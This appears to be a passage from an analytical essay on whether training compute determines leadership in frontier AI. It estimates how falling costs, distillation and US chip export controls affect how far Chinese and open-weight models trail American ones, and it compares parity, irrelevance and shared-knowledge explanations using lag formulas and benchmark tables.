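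Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open-weight models. He found that researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100s. But his figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale. The compute that innovations require was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Ho also cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 and said that many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. A developer with few chips can therefore come up with good ideas, but is less able than one with many chips to find out which will work at the frontier.

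### A $100 million capability, two years later

Suppose that reaching some level of ability costs $100 million in training today.

| | 3-fold annual fall | 10-fold annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 million | $100 million |
| After 6 months | $58 million | $32 million |
| After 1 year | $33 million | $10 million |
| After 18 months | $19 million | $3.2 million |
| After 2 years | $11 million | $1 million |

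These are falls in dollar cost. A threefold fall in compute in a year is closer to a 4.5-fold fall in dollars, because chip performance per dollar is growing by 49 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

A rival that can spend only $10 million, a tenth of the original cost, has to wait until the cost falls to its budget. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the wait in years is ln(10) ÷ ln(r), which is about 25 months at threefold and 12 months at tenfold. In practice the rival's budget grows as well. If it grows 3.5-fold a year, as training costs at the frontier do, the wait becomes ln(10) ÷ ln(3.5 × r), or about 12 months at threefold and 8 months at tenfold. With the same growth, a rival with half the leader's budget would wait two to four months.

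Meanwhile, the leader's budget also grows, reaching about $1.2 billion after two years. If costs fall threefold a year, this buys a model that would cost $11 billion to train today, and the rival's $120 million or so buys one that would cost $1.1 billion. The rival passed the original $100 million level long ago, but it still spends only a tenth as much as the leader and is still about a year behind in capability. The fall in cost helps both equally, so it affects how long the rival's delay is but doesn't close the gap.

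By the same arithmetic, a long lead is hard to build by spending. A developer trying to stay a year ahead would need 3.5 × r times its rival's budget, which is about 10 times at a threefold fall and 35 times at a tenfold fall. The 26-fold gap implied by the Llama models lies within that range, and the whole range is far beyond the advantage that any leading American developer has over another.

### Why followers' costs fall faster

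The example assumes that leader and follower benefit from the same fall in costs, which favors the follower. Scher's 20-fold figure describes catching up, and part of that fall depends on someone having already reached the level. Others then know the level is possible and can train on data generated by the leader's model. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it copied and took about 3 percent of the compute to train. The first developer to reach a level has no model to copy and bears the full cost, so the catch-up rate can't be used to predict how much the next level will cost.

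The market had a similar split in November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, open-weight models offered most of the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models made up most of the models with the fewest errors. Many suppliers sold the previous year's level of ability cheaply, but only a few offered the best available, at high prices.

Estimates of falling costs can't measure whether one developer has better methods than the others, which partly determines who reaches the next level first. Ho has acknowledged that his 2024 model treated all laboratories as equally good at any given time, an assumption he calls clearly false. A developer whose private methods improved faster than everyone else's could pull ahead for years while the published average stayed the same.

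## Developers that competed with far less compute

Claim 4 was that developers with a tenth or less of the leader's compute would fall out of contention. So far they haven't. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai trained their 2025 models with less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI probably used for GPT-5, and most of those models were within eight months of the American frontier. But no Chinese developer has led, and these companies got help from American chips and from the outputs of American models. In late 2026 the US government and the American labs started to cut off their access to both.

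### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, the following month. The figure of about $6 million that alarmed investors comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, where the company priced 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.6 million.

DeepSeek's figures for V3 are credible. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size would cost between about $4 million and $19 million at the utilization and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume. DeepSeek's reported chip-hours imply that its chips ran at about 34 percent of peak speed, which is near the top of the assumed range but plausible.

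DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 covers one final training run and, according to its report, leaves out earlier research and experiments. If final runs made up the same share of research compute spending at DeepSeek as at Z.ai and MiniMax, V3's compute cost roughly $25 million to $45 million, not counting salaries. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, which would be worth over $1 billion at $25,000 each, more than 200 times the $5.6 million figure.

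Turning V3 into R1 cost even less. DeepSeek later disclosed in *Nature* that it took about 147,000 more chip-hours, or $294,000. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, including V3's training. That is probably a little high, because the increase over V3 would require the chips to run at about full speed, which no real run reaches.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1's compute with an estimated 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1. The o1 estimate is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards. If the estimate is right, R1 used a tenth of o1's compute. R1 scored 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a little over three points below o1. That gap is about three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

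DeepSeek's later models did less well. V3.2, from December 2025, scored 146.5, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed over seven months earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and found it about eight months behind the frontier.

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results and included two that developers could not have trained on.

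| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

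The gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro is small on well-known public tests and large on the others. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead on CAISI's overall scale, so it would solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI has a stake in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. But it committed to the benchmarks in advance, which makes the result easier to trust.

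DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI compared. CAISI had found that earlier DeepSeek models cost more and performed worse than American ones.

### Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings provide the firmest figures on Chinese compute spending. According to Denain and Wu, Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, roughly 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. The real gap was probably larger, because OpenAI's spending was growing fast and its figure covers an earlier period, although Z.ai's figure leaves out any hardware it owns.

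Moonshot and Alibaba have published nothing comparable, but Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many Chinese models. The table below lists some of these estimates, along with the first American model known to have scored higher than each Chinese model. The gaps in months are minimums, because American scores rise in jumps and an unlisted model may have passed the same level sooner.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | American model that had already scored higher | Months earlier |
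|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 | o1 | 1 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 | o3 | 3 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.6 | o3 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | o3 | 8 |
| Z.ai GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 | o3 | 8 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 6 |

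Every model in the table used 11 to 17 times less compute than GPT-5, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and roughly a hundred times less than Grok 4. Between R1 and Kimi K2.5, the best Chinese score rose nine points in a year while training compute rose by less than 50%. The frontier gained about 14 points in the same time. Ho and colleagues estimate that a developer that improved only its methods and data should progress at about half the frontier's pace, and the Chinese labs did a little better than that.

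Z.ai is the clearest counterexample to claim 4, because both its spending and its training compute are known to be far below the threshold. Its GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, matched the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In the following months, GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model does programming tasks by itself. GLM-5.4, released on November 23, has 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it perform like models three to four times its size.

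MiniMax is weaker evidence. It has a smaller budget than Z.ai, and about 40 percent of its final training compute in 2025 went to Hailuo 02, a video model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's analysis, counts Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as China's frontier labs, but not MiniMax. Claim 4 may be true of MiniMax.

Alibaba plans to spend over $50 billion on infrastructure in three years, so it is poor only relative to its American rivals. It releases most of its Qwen models as open weights but keeps the best ones closed. Qwen 3.6 Max, a closed model, came out on the same day in April 2026 as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and scored 150.2 to Kimi's 151.6, a difference within the margin of error. *The Vanishing Moat*, a blog post by just-a-tourist, reports that its successor, Qwen 3.8, has 2.4 trillion parameters and that open models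 are level with the frontier.

Moonshot has had the best Chinese model for much of the past year. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out, though behind the leading American ones. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model in the world. In October it launched an upgrade that was better at coding and financial research. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot deliberately made the upgrade worse at cyberattacks.

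### Measuring the lag

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026, up from three in an estimate from October 2025. The two groups overlap heavily, because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models.

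The four-month figure may be too low. The same analysis puts the average gap at 8 ECI points, which the frontier takes about seven months to gain. OpenAI took eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a gain of about the same size.

Kimi K3's lag depends even more on the measure. scaling01 puts K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, based on a preliminary score of 155.5. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index came from agentic tasks and short coding problems, which developers can train for directly, whereas the ECI also accounts for how hard each benchmark is. K3 did badly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, trailing a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

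*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skill in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Measure | What it compares | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models | End of 2025 | 7 |
| ECI, average since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | May 2026 | 4 |
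| CAISI's benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | May 2026 | 8 |
| UK AISI's cyber tests | Open-weight and closed models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Preliminary ECI | Kimi K3 and the frontier | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 and the frontier | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch AI's cyber estimate | GLM-5.3 and closed models | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Newspapers more often give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage of benchmark scores. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cited 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about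 3 percent.

These percentages are a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time, and they shrink as a benchmark saturates, even if the weaker model isn't catching up. At the end of October Artificial Analysis made its index harder by adding realistic software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished tests. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先*, a Chinese commentary on the new ranking, notes that a Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world dropped sharply. By early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12th with 47 points, 28 percent below Claude Fable 5.2's 65. 祁 thinks the new index is fairer because it tests whether a model can work by itself for a long time.

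### Three ways to make up for less compute

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute could stay competitive. The smaller developer could invent better methods, copy its rival's methods, or train on its rival's outputs. Each approach would keep it competitive only if the approach benefited it much more than its rival.

Inventing new methods looks like the least promising way to compete with less compute. DeepSeek has produced influential methods, and a company short of chips has a reason to try risky ideas that might save compute. A failed attempt also wastes less when training runs are small. But testing ideas at scale takes compute, and richer labs can offer researchers higher salaries. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer,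 scaling laws and reasoning models, and neither was short of compute.

Copying has worked quickly in some cases. A small academic team built a rival to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of seeing its results and with about half the compute. The rival scored 80 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI also repeats a rumor that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

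A developer that copies the leader still has to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. Leaders also get ideas from the developers that copy them, and developers of open models give theirs away. Even with copying, Z.ai and MiniMax have still had to pay for their own experiments.

Distillation is the strongest of the three. After DeepSeek trained Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the models reached scores that would otherwise have taken several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Those tests are narrow, but Epoch AI also found signs of a several-fold saving across many benchmarks. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data.

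Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough for the Qwen models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs and counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax alone. At roughly 10,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total more than 100 billion tokens, still less than 1 percent of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

Small models can learn only so much from larger ones, however. R1 scored 72 percent on GPQA Diamond, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its outputs scored 62 percent, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34 percent. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than at other work. The leader can keep its best model private, and a follower that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

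Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it, and that the other two routes may not give the developer with less compute an advantage. It calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would change this conclusion. The measured lags fit the conclusion fairly well. The estimate from the Llama models implies that a tenfold gap in training compute should put a developer about eight months behind, and a 15-fold gap about ten. The Chinese models in the table had gaps of 11 to 17 times and were one to eight months behind. If distillation cut a tenfold gap to about threefold, the expected lag would be four months, which is what Edwards and Emberson found for open-weight models.

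### The case that they have caught up

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence that developers with less compute can compete. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, and all three rivals were less than two months old. K3 also came first in a ranking of web page design based on people's votes, and it matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. That skill could be especially useful to a company with few chips.

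Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the view that Chinese models are six to eight months behind. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, his report put the gap at a couple of weeks. It is hard to beat a model on a task just by imitating it, and Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the company behind the web design ranking, told The Information that K3 challenged the belief that Chinese models advance only by learning from American ones.

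Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that the US has three frontier labs while China has dozens of capable ones that take turns in the lead. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have each had the best Chinese model within the past two years. A forecast that any one of them will fall behind could be correct even if the group keeps up. Having many labs also makes the group look stronger than its typical member, because analysts measure the lag from whichever lab's bet succeeded.

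Later tests weakened the claim of parity. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the program, whereas the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 still made real progress, beating GLM-5.2 on both tests.

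K3's size explains some of that progress. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* points out that K3's preliminary ECI score falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and that Moonshot can't repeat such a large increase in size soon. K3 isn't especially cheap either. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3*, OpenAI's model scores 46 at its lowest effort setting and costs $0.82 a task, while K3 scores 44 at its highest and costs $2.00.

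K3's lag also looked short because American labs were holding models back. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 but didn't sell it to the public. scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161 and projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would reach that level at the end of December 2026, nearly nine months after the preview. scaling01 also predicted that nobody would talk about parity once OpenAI and Anthropic released their next models. Both companies had released them by September, and by December 祁 was asking why the US had pulled ahead again.

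### Chip export controls as a test

Export controls that withhold chips from China are a natural experiment on whether compute decides who stays in contention. If it does, the controls should have lengthened China's lag.

In October 2022 the US stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a license. Nvidia then offered the H800, which was nearly as fast but had slower connections between chips. A year later the US restricted the H800 too, and Nvidia began selling the much weaker H20. The US halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200, though China's government then kept most Chinese companies from buying it.

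The lag didn't grow over these four years. It was 14 months at its longest, has averaged seven months since 2023, and was about five months for Kimi K3 at its release. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the forecasts.

But the controls took away much less compute than one would expect from the rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally for a year. Smugglers and foreign sellers supplied more than half of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, by the estimates in the section on governments. Chinese developers also rented chips abroad, which the export rules on hardware didn't cover. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell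 chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips in July to train Kimi K4, a much larger successor to K3.

Nobody knows how Chinese labs would have done without export controls. They might have caught up. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has hardly changed over time and that this is why Chinese labs' lag hasn't changed. If so, the record so far doesn't show what a larger compute gap would do. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

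The Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centers, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is a stronger test because its licensing requirements target rented chips. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with its plans told Reuters that the interval could stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It now hopes to finish by the end of the year, but the rule could push the release into 2027.

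These accounts come from unnamed people, and companies that want a rule softened have reason to call it harmful. Outside predictions are similar, though. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates a possible lag of up to nine months, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes developers losing several of their usual methods at once.

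If the Chinese lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to fewer chips and how much to less access to American models. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, and one Reuters source blamed this for part of GLM-5.5's delay. That account is probably the best evidence that distillation mattered. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), another Reuters article, which Deccan Chronicle carried a week before that report, warned that distillation could undercut the chip controls.

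Slower releases alone would lengthen the lag. If each new Moonshot model came out five months behind the frontier, as K3 did, and releases were six months apart, the company's best model would be eight months behind on average and 11 months behind just before its successor arrived. With releases a year apart, those figures would be 11 and 17 months, and Moonshot would spend part of each cycle outside the one-year limit in claim 4. Other Chinese labs would release models in between, so China's lag would grow less than Moonshot's unless the rule slowed all of them at the same time.

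## Three explanations for why rivals stayed close

So far no developer has gained the lasting lead that claim 5 describes. The best American models have stayed within months of each other. This could mean that computing power matters less than the forecasters thought, as many people conclude, but developers with similar amounts of compute would stay about this close even if compute decided everything. A one-year lead would take roughly ten times a rival's effective compute, and no leading American developer has that advantage over another. Claim 5 will therefore probably prove wrong for companies, unless AI speeds up one company's research much more than its rivals', but it could still prove right for countries.

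### Parity, irrelevance and shared knowledge

According to the compute-parity explanation, rivals stay close because capability rises with effective compute and the leading developers have similar amounts of it. On this view, the gap between them would widen if one got far more compute than the others.

The compute-irrelevance explanation is that rivals stay close because extra compute gives a developer little advantage. Ideas, data or talent would then decide who leads, and a developer could have ten times its rival's chips without getting clearly better models. People often confuse this with the milder view that having 50 percent more chips makes little difference. That view is probably right, but it also follows from the parity explanation, so it isn't evidence that compute doesn't matter.

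Rivals could also stay close because they share knowledge and suppliers. Researchers publish papers, gossip and change employers, and most developers buy or rent chips from the same few companies. Epoch AI adds a "four-minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough shows the others that something is possible and they work hard to repeat it. But people and ideas move in both directions. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute, while many others have left universities for the richest labs. This sharing keeps everyone's methods similar but doesn't clearly favor developers with fewer chips.

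Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's study of treaties to pause AI development, puts shared knowledge into an equation:

follower's progress per month = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Gan sets δ, the share of the gap that leaks to the follower each month, at about 0.106. At that rate, a follower that starts six months behind gets 81 percent of its early progress from the leader's ideas. It would still need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely, because less leaks as the gap closes. Gan chose these values to fit a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its strength.

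### From a compute gap to a lag in months

Suppose two developers use the same methods and the leader always has R times the rival's compute. The effective compute of both grows by a factor G each year. The rival reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold, which takes τ years:

G^τ = R, so τ = ln R ÷ ln G

A reasonable value for G is 10, which follows from Aschenbrenner's trend lines of half an order of magnitude a year from hardware and another half from algorithms. Epoch AI's growth rate for training compute and the eight-month halving time for algorithms give about 14. The earlier estimate from the Llama models, that a one-year lead takes 26 times the compute, corresponds to a G of 26 in the same formula.

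| Leader's compute compared with the rival's | Rival's lag if G = 10 | Rival's lag if G = 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 2.7 times | 5.2 months | 3.7 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 17 months |

The 2.7 in the table is the ratio of the largest to the smallest of the five American fleets at the end of 2025. If only compute mattered, the five developers should have been within about five months of each other, and apart from Meta they roughly were.

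The formula assumes that more effective compute gives a better model, but doesn't include how much better. A twofold gap therefore produces a lag of 3.6 months whether a year of growth in compute greatly improves a model or barely improves it. So we can learn almost nothing about how much compute matters from seeing rivals a few months apart.

Compute would make a clear difference if one developer stopped getting more of it. If that developer kept its existing chips and improved its methods 2.8-fold a year, while its rivals made the same improvements and also increased their training compute fivefold a year, its effective compute would grow 2.8-fold a year and theirs 14-fold. It would fall behind by 1 − ln 2.8 ÷ ln 14, or 0.61 years, every year. After three years it would be 22 months behind, although it started level with them.

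Developers' methods differ, so R has to be the ratio of effective compute. A rival with half the chips and methods that are twice as efficient is level with the leader. Efficiency differences that large are common, since the regression on 809 models found a 41-fold gap between a typical company's more and less efficient models. These differences are probably why the developer with more chips often had the worse model when its advantage in chips was less than twofold. A lag of 3.6 months is also hard to measure, because it is about four points on the ECI and most scores have a margin of error of two or three.

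### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

Whether a gap closes also depends on how one measures it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer that triples its spending every year with a developer on a fixed budget. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.36 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods cut the compute they need 2.8-fold. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.8-fold a year for the developer on a fixed budget and about 11-fold for the frontier developer. The paper calls a measure "meek", after the meek who inherit the earth, if the gap between the two developers' scores eventually vanishes, and "mighty" if it does not.

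They proved that every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers' scores keep rising toward the same ceiling and the difference between them has to shrink to nothing. One such measure is how often a chess program beats the human world champion. In the 1990s only a very powerful computer could beat the champion, but now any cheap smartphone can. More computing power still makes a program stronger, but no program can win more than 100 percent of its games.

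Their second theorem covers measures without an upper limit. Such a measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. (The proof also assumes that the measure's growth eventually settles into a steady pattern.) The threshold is a double logarithm because both developers' compute grows exponentially. The logarithm of each one's compute therefore rises linearly, about 1.8 times as fast for the frontier developer. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference of about 0.6. The gap between the developers therefore becomes permanent on a measure that follows log log C, and it widens forever on one that grows faster.

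Log log C grows extremely slowly, so most measures without a ceiling are mighty. One is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. It has grown roughly as a power of training compute, far faster than a double logarithm. The constants that Fogelson and colleagues used give these results for two developers that start level when GPT-4 comes out in March 2023:

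| | March 2025 | March 2028 | March 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | 51% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | 30% | 69% | 97% |
| Time horizon, frontier | 1.1 hours | 37 hours | 14,000 hours |
| Time horizon, fixed budget | 0.4 hours | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they assume a seven-month doubling time taken from older models. The gap in success rates between the two developers is 22 percentage points in 2025 and 27 in 2028, and then falls to 3, while the gap in working hours keeps widening. Because the gap on a bounded measure such as the success rate grows before it shrinks, a theorem about the long run is little help in judging forecasts for 2028 or 2030.

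The developer on a fixed budget follows the frontier's path at 55 percent of the frontier's speed, so it falls another five months behind every year. It could still almost catch up on benchmarks while this lag grows, because benchmark scores have a maximum. The percentage gaps that newspapers report between American and Chinese models are limited in the same way.

The leading American developers, by contrast, all raise their budgets every year. If one of them always has half the leader's compute, its lag stays at 3.6 months. If time horizons double every seven months, its horizon is always about 70 percent of the leader's, or seven hours when the leader reaches ten and 70 when the leader reaches 100. The gap in hours widens, and whether that matters depends on what customers or governments want the models to do.

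Fogelson and colleagues point out that the theorems don't cover prizes that go to whoever ranks first, because a tiny advantage is then enough to win. The forecasts treated AGI as such a prize. If AGI is a threshold that matters mostly for what people can do once they cross it, the fixed-budget developer also gets there, but later. Export controls would then delay a rival without holding it back permanently. If the leaders kept some of their methods secret, the delay would be longer but still temporary, as long as shared progress didn't stop entirely.

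### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most when compute changes sharply.

| Event | Compute parity | Compute irrelevance | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap in compute grows from twofold to tenfold | The lag grows from about 4 months to 12 | The lag doesn't change | The lag grows, then levels off |
| A developer gets no new chips | It falls behind by about 7 more months each year | It keeps up | It slips, then holds on while it can still learn from the leader |
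| Compute goes to whoever has the revenue to rent it | The developer with the best-selling model pulls away from rivals that can't match its spending | Spending has little effect on the ranking | Rivals stay close until the leader hides its methods and models |

The lag levels off in the last column because of Gan's equation. If the leader advances at a steady speed and a follower does no research of its own, the gap settles where the progress that leaks to the follower each month equals the leader's own. The lag is then 1 ÷ δ, about nine months at Gan's value of δ, however much compute the leader has. Under the parity explanation, the lag has no maximum.

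The gap between the largest and smallest American fleets widened during 2025, from a ratio of 2.1 to 2.7. By the formula, that should have added only about 1.3 months to the lag, too little to detect. Chinese developers provide a better test because their compute gap is larger. They used 11 to 17 times less training compute than GPT-5, which implies a lag of 12 to 15 months if G is 10 and 9 to 10 months if G is 26. Their lag has averaged seven months since 2023, which is shorter than either estimate.

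If the strong form of the irrelevance explanation were right, a gap of more than tenfold in training compute should have produced no consistent lag, yet Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Parity alone doesn't fit either, because the lag should have been longer than seven months. At G = 10, a developer seven months behind has about a quarter of the leader's effective compute, but Chinese developers had less than a tenth of the training compute. Better access to others' knowledge, mainly through distillation, may therefore have been worth a factor of three or four.

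The data are hard to interpret, though. Epoch AI notes that the gap in training compute between the best American and Chinese models has grown somewhat, while the gap in capability has not. That would count against parity, but reasoning models arrived in the same period and gave an unusually large boost to every developer that mastered them. Some of the best-funded models, such as Grok 3 and Grok 4, were also probably inefficient for their size, which makes American training compute look more useful than it was.

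A study of model rankings casts some doubt on the shared-knowledge explanation. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers improve most in the skills where they lag. If they were catching up by absorbing rivals' ideas, a developer should improve more when its best rival is further ahead. The researchers found no evidence of this after controlling for the quality of the developer's previous model. They suggest that shared benchmarks give developers similar goals and that early gains are easier because returns diminish, though they can't identify the mechanism. Their test also controls for progress common to all developers in a given quarter, so it could miss knowledge that spreads to everyone at once. The result is therefore stronger evidence against followers copying particular skills from the leader than against shared knowledge in general.

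The first real test of what happens when a developer loses its chips is the November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The earlier export controls weren't a clean test. SpaceXAI's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic isn't a test either, because SpaceXAI's own compute still grew.

If the new rule stops a developer's compute from growing, the parity explanation implies that its lag will grow by about seven months a year, which a comparison at the end of 2027 should be able to detect. If the rule had really cut off the chips and Chinese models trailed by no more than they do now, that would be strong evidence for the irrelevance explanation. If the lag grew for a while and then stopped at nine or ten months, shared knowledge would be the better explanation.

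Compute may follow revenue, since developers with money can rent chips fairly quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and argues that more revenue pays for more compute. If both kept this up for a year and spent the same share on compute, Anthropic's compute would grow 2.5 to 3.3 times as much as OpenAI's. By the formula, that is worth five or six months. But few companies grow tenfold for long, and OpenAI can also raise money from investors. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

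The rental market may be one reason rivals stayed close. Epoch AI estimates that the top labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a developer with enough money can take chips from other users instead of its closest rivals. Several developers have been able to do this at once. Epoch AI thinks the top labs' share may become much larger within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. They would more often have to take chips from each other, and a company that couldn't pay would fall behind.

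Developers can see from their own experiments what they gain from more compute, and they keep paying for it. This is evidence that compute matters, but only mild evidence, because they also need chips to serve customers.

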